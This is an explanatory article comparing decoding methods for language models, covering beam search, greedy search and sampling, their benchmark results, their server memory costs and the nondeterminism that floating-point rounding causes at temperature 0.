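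Such methods are known to favour candidates that the metric overrates. As with beam search over reasoning steps, a larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate whose score is too high by chance. The choice will also reflect any systematic bias in the metric, such as one towards a certain style.

Wu and colleagues therefore also judged the results with other metrics. With many candidates, the independent samples sometimes scored higher on COMET, but the sequential ones always scored higher on MetricX-24. Their study had no beam search baseline, so it doesn't show whether using a metric to choose among 30 samples would beat a beam of 5, which takes much less computation.

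Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses among candidates by measuring their similarity to each other, has a mixed practical record. In Wiher and colleagues' translation tests, its COMET scores were no better than those of greedy search (0.547 against 0.548 into English and 0.605 against 0.613 into German). Beam search with a beam of 5 scored higher, at 0.561 and 0.622. The candidates included the outputs of the other decoding methods, so minimum Bayes risk decoding could have matched beam search by choosing its output every time, but it often chose a different candidate based on its similarity measure.

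### Summaries and dialogue

Wiher and colleagues asked five people to rate 200 outputs per decoding method on an eight-point scale. The summaries came from a model trained on news articles, and the dialogue came from DialoGPT, an early chat model.

| Decoding method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 5 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Diverse beam search | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Greedy | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 30 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
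| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.85 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 1.8 | 3.3 |

For summaries, beam search was clearly best, and greedy search did worse than top-k and nucleus sampling. In dialogue, greedy search did as well as any method, which is surprising because many chat systems now sample. But the raters judged whether each reply was natural and suited the conversation, so a system that always gave the same safe reply would not have lost many points.

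Beam search lost its advantage in summarisation when Shi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B before instruction tuning. On two sets of news articles, it scored 21.9 and 20.7 on ROUGE-L, against 27.2 and 23.4 for greedy search. After instruction tuning, beam search scored slightly higher than greedy search on both sets.

### Code, mathematics and articles

Shi and colleagues compared 14 decoding methods, tuning each method's settings separately for every test. The table shows results for four of the methods with Llama 2 7B, before and after instruction tuning. Scores on the first two tests are the percentage of problems solved. In the third test, the model continues news articles, and the score is MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, multiplied by 100.

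| Test | Model | Greedy | Beam | Temperature | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP) | Before tuning | 17.8 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| Programming (MBPP) | After tuning | 17.2 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Before tuning | 13.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | After tuning | 24.8 | 28.8 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| News articles | Before tuning | 40.1 | 41.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
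| News articles | After tuning | 58.3 | 71.0 | 83.8 | 76.8 |

Beam search was the best of these four methods for code and mathematics. Both greedy and beam search were far behind for articles, mostly because their output was repetitive. Sampling at a chosen temperature came close to greedy search or beat it on the problems with definite answers, but the best temperatures were often as low as 0.1 or 0.2, where sampling is nearly greedy.

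Instruction tuning narrowed most of the differences between decoding methods. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's greater confidence. On the mathematics problems, the average entropy of its next-token probabilities fell from 1.05 to 0.27, which left fewer plausible tokens for the methods to choose from. The tuned model also repeated itself much less.

Beam search also lost its advantage over greedy search on the mathematics problems when the tuned model was large enough. It scored 4.0 points higher than greedy search with the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points higher with the 13-billion one, but 1.1 points lower with the 70-billion one. These results cover only one family of models from 2023, but they give little reason to expect beam search to help much in a large, well-tuned model.

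Sampling also allows self-consistency, a method that greedy search can't use and beam search isn't designed for. The program samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. With 20 solutions, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model solved up to 37.8% of the mathematics problems, compared with 28.8% using beam search, its best deterministic method. The base model improved from 17.7% to 22.1%. The best temperature for the tuned model rose to 0.9, since voting only helps when the solutions differ.

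The comparison is uneven because generating 20 solutions takes more computation than a beam of 4 or 8. But wrong solutions tend to scatter over many answers while correct ones reach the same answer, so a majority vote can find the right answer even if no single solution is very probable. Voting works only when answers are easy to compare, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for essays.

### Why chat services sample

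Sampling's quality advantage is clearest in open-ended writing. In Wiher and colleagues' story test with the larger GPT-2 model, most stories from greedy and beam search ended in repetition, compared with 0.5% of those from top-k sampling and 5.7% of those from nucleus sampling. Greedy and beam search also had trouble with length. Greedy stories averaged 922 tokens, while those from a beam of 5 averaged 287.

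For ordinary requests to a chat model, quality matters less in choosing a decoding method. On AlpacaEval, a broad test of instruction following, the tuned Llama 2 7B model beat a reference model's answers 76.4% of the time with greedy search, 77.9% with beam search and 78.0% with nucleus sampling. Beam search was slightly more accurate on facts. In short biographies and similar texts, 47.8% of the facts stated with beam search were correct, compared with 44.7% for greedy search and 44.8% for nucleus sampling.

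A commercial service also has to handle stories, code and conversation with one set of defaults, and sampling avoids the worst failures in stories. Shi and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 let developers adjust only temperature and nucleus sampling. In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues consider beam search suitable where output length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and less suitable for dialogue and stories. They still describe greedy search as widely used and commonly available, though some makers of reasoning models advise against it.

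Software for running language models reflects these preferences. vLLM is a popular open program that serves models to many users at once. Its sampling settings generally follow OpenAI's interface but add beam search, which that interface lacks (vLLM, *sampling params*). In nm-vllm, an older variant, beam search was off by default and the temperature was 1, with no top-k or nucleus cut-off, so a developer who changed nothing got unrestricted sampling (nm-vllm, *Sampling Parameters*).

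### What a beam costs a server

A Transformer stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Each hypothesis in a beam needs its own cache entries for its recent tokens. According to Luo and colleagues, the cache takes 131 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 8B and 524 for Llama 2 7B, which has an older design.

If Llama 3 8B receives a 1,000-token prompt and writes a 1,000-token answer, a single hypothesis needs about 262 megabytes of memory, at 131 kB per token. A beam of 5 needs 1.3 gigabytes if each hypothesis keeps its own copy of the prompt. If they share one copy, the total is 131 MB + 5 × 131 MB, or 786 megabytes, which is three times what greedy search needs. For a reasoning chain of 30,000 tokens, each hypothesis needs 3.9 gigabytes and a beam of 5 needs nearly 20, although hypotheses with the same beginning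 can share some of that.

Beam search can take only slightly longer than greedy search when the server has little else to do. To write one token, a graphics processor has to read all the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve several hypotheses. This helps explain why Shi and colleagues found that beam search took only 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy search with one request at a time, with the ratio growing as the text got longer.

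A busy server already groups many users' requests into a batch and uses each reading of the weights for all of them. A beam of 5 takes up five places in the batch that could have gone to other users, so it uses closer to five times as much server capacity as greedy search. The program also has to compare the hypotheses at every step and rearrange the cache when some drop out. Newer versions of vLLM run beam search outside their core engine, which makes it slower than before.

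Beam search is also poorly suited to chat, where users expect to see the answer as the model writes it. Each token is final with greedy search or sampling, but beam search may drop its leading hypothesis a few tokens later, and the service would then have to replace words that the user has already read.

### Greedy search in benchmarks

Researchers who test language models often generate one greedy answer per question. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects scores. They ran seven models on a range of tests with greedy search and then with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1, repeating the sampling 16 to 128 times. The table gives results for three of the models, with sampled scores averaged over the runs.

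| Test | GPT-4-Turbo, greedy / sampled | Llama 3 8B, greedy / sampled | Qwen2 7B, greedy / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Technical requests (Arena-Hard) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Redux) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
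| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |

Greedy search scored higher on most tests, by the widest margins in programming, where one badly chosen token can break a program. AlpacaEval was the main exception, which Song and colleagues suggest is because its questions are easier and more often call for information than for code.

The choice of decoding method can also change which model looks better. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 7B was slightly ahead of Llama 3 8B with greedy search but 2.3 points behind with sampling. Single sampled runs are unreliable too, as Qwen2 7B's best and worst runs on the programming test differed by 27.4 points.

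Song and colleagues compared greedy search with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1, a setting that puts sampling at a disadvantage because it sometimes produces very improbable tokens. Shi and colleagues tuned the temperature and found sampling slightly better than greedy search on the same mathematics test. Song and colleagues' results therefore show the risk of unrestricted sampling more than a general advantage of greedy search.

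One of their examples also shows how little a single greedy answer can prove. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost exceeds $10 per class. The answer is four, because $60 divided by six classes is $10. Qwen2 7B gave the right answer with greedy search but was wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Even with greedy search, it reached the answer by faulty reasoning, calculating a price of $6 per class and subtracting that from the $10 limit, which happens to give four. A benchmark that uses only greedy search would count this as a problem the model can solve.

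### Different outputs at temperature 0

Many researchers choose greedy search because they expect a prompt to produce the same text every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists model evaluation, automated judging, software tests and distillation among the uses that rely on this repeatability. But even at temperature 0, the text can vary depending on which other requests the server is processing.

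The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. In BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

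A graphics processor adds many such numbers for every logit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out that commercial services are not deterministic even at temperature 0. Willison (2025) reports in *11th September 2025* that the lab attributed this mostly to changes in the server's load, which alter the batch size, rather than to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many people had believed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people send requests at the same moment.

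These differences are tiny and usually harmless, because the most probable token tends to be well ahead. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, they can change which one is picked. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy search therefore picked a different word in each run, and the rest of the text could differ too.

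Yuan and colleagues ran greedy search on four models under 12 conditions, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these conditions, in percentage points. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
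|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models, which varied more because their long chains of thought contain many near-ties. The AIME figures also look large because the contest has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Even so, 9.15 points is a lot. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. For the model with the 9.15-point figure, response length on the same AIME problem varied by about 9,200 tokens, perhaps partly because only some runs fell into a loop.

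Changing the software can have a similar effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the program that computes attention, and the generated text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma cites a survey in which one reasoning model's score on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs with the same decoding settings. Some of that difference came from the programs' defaults, which a researcher can correct, and some from rounding. A change in the text doesn't always change the score, so Verma advises measuring the two separately.

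Software can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model or uses more memory. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The developers of SGLang, another serving program, built on that approach. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that two separate training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model then produced identical results.

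For evaluation, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per question and reporting the average with error bars, when computing power allows. They recommend a single greedy run only with 32-bit calculations. Averaging also shows how often a model solves a problem, which would have revealed that the answer to the karate question was lucky.
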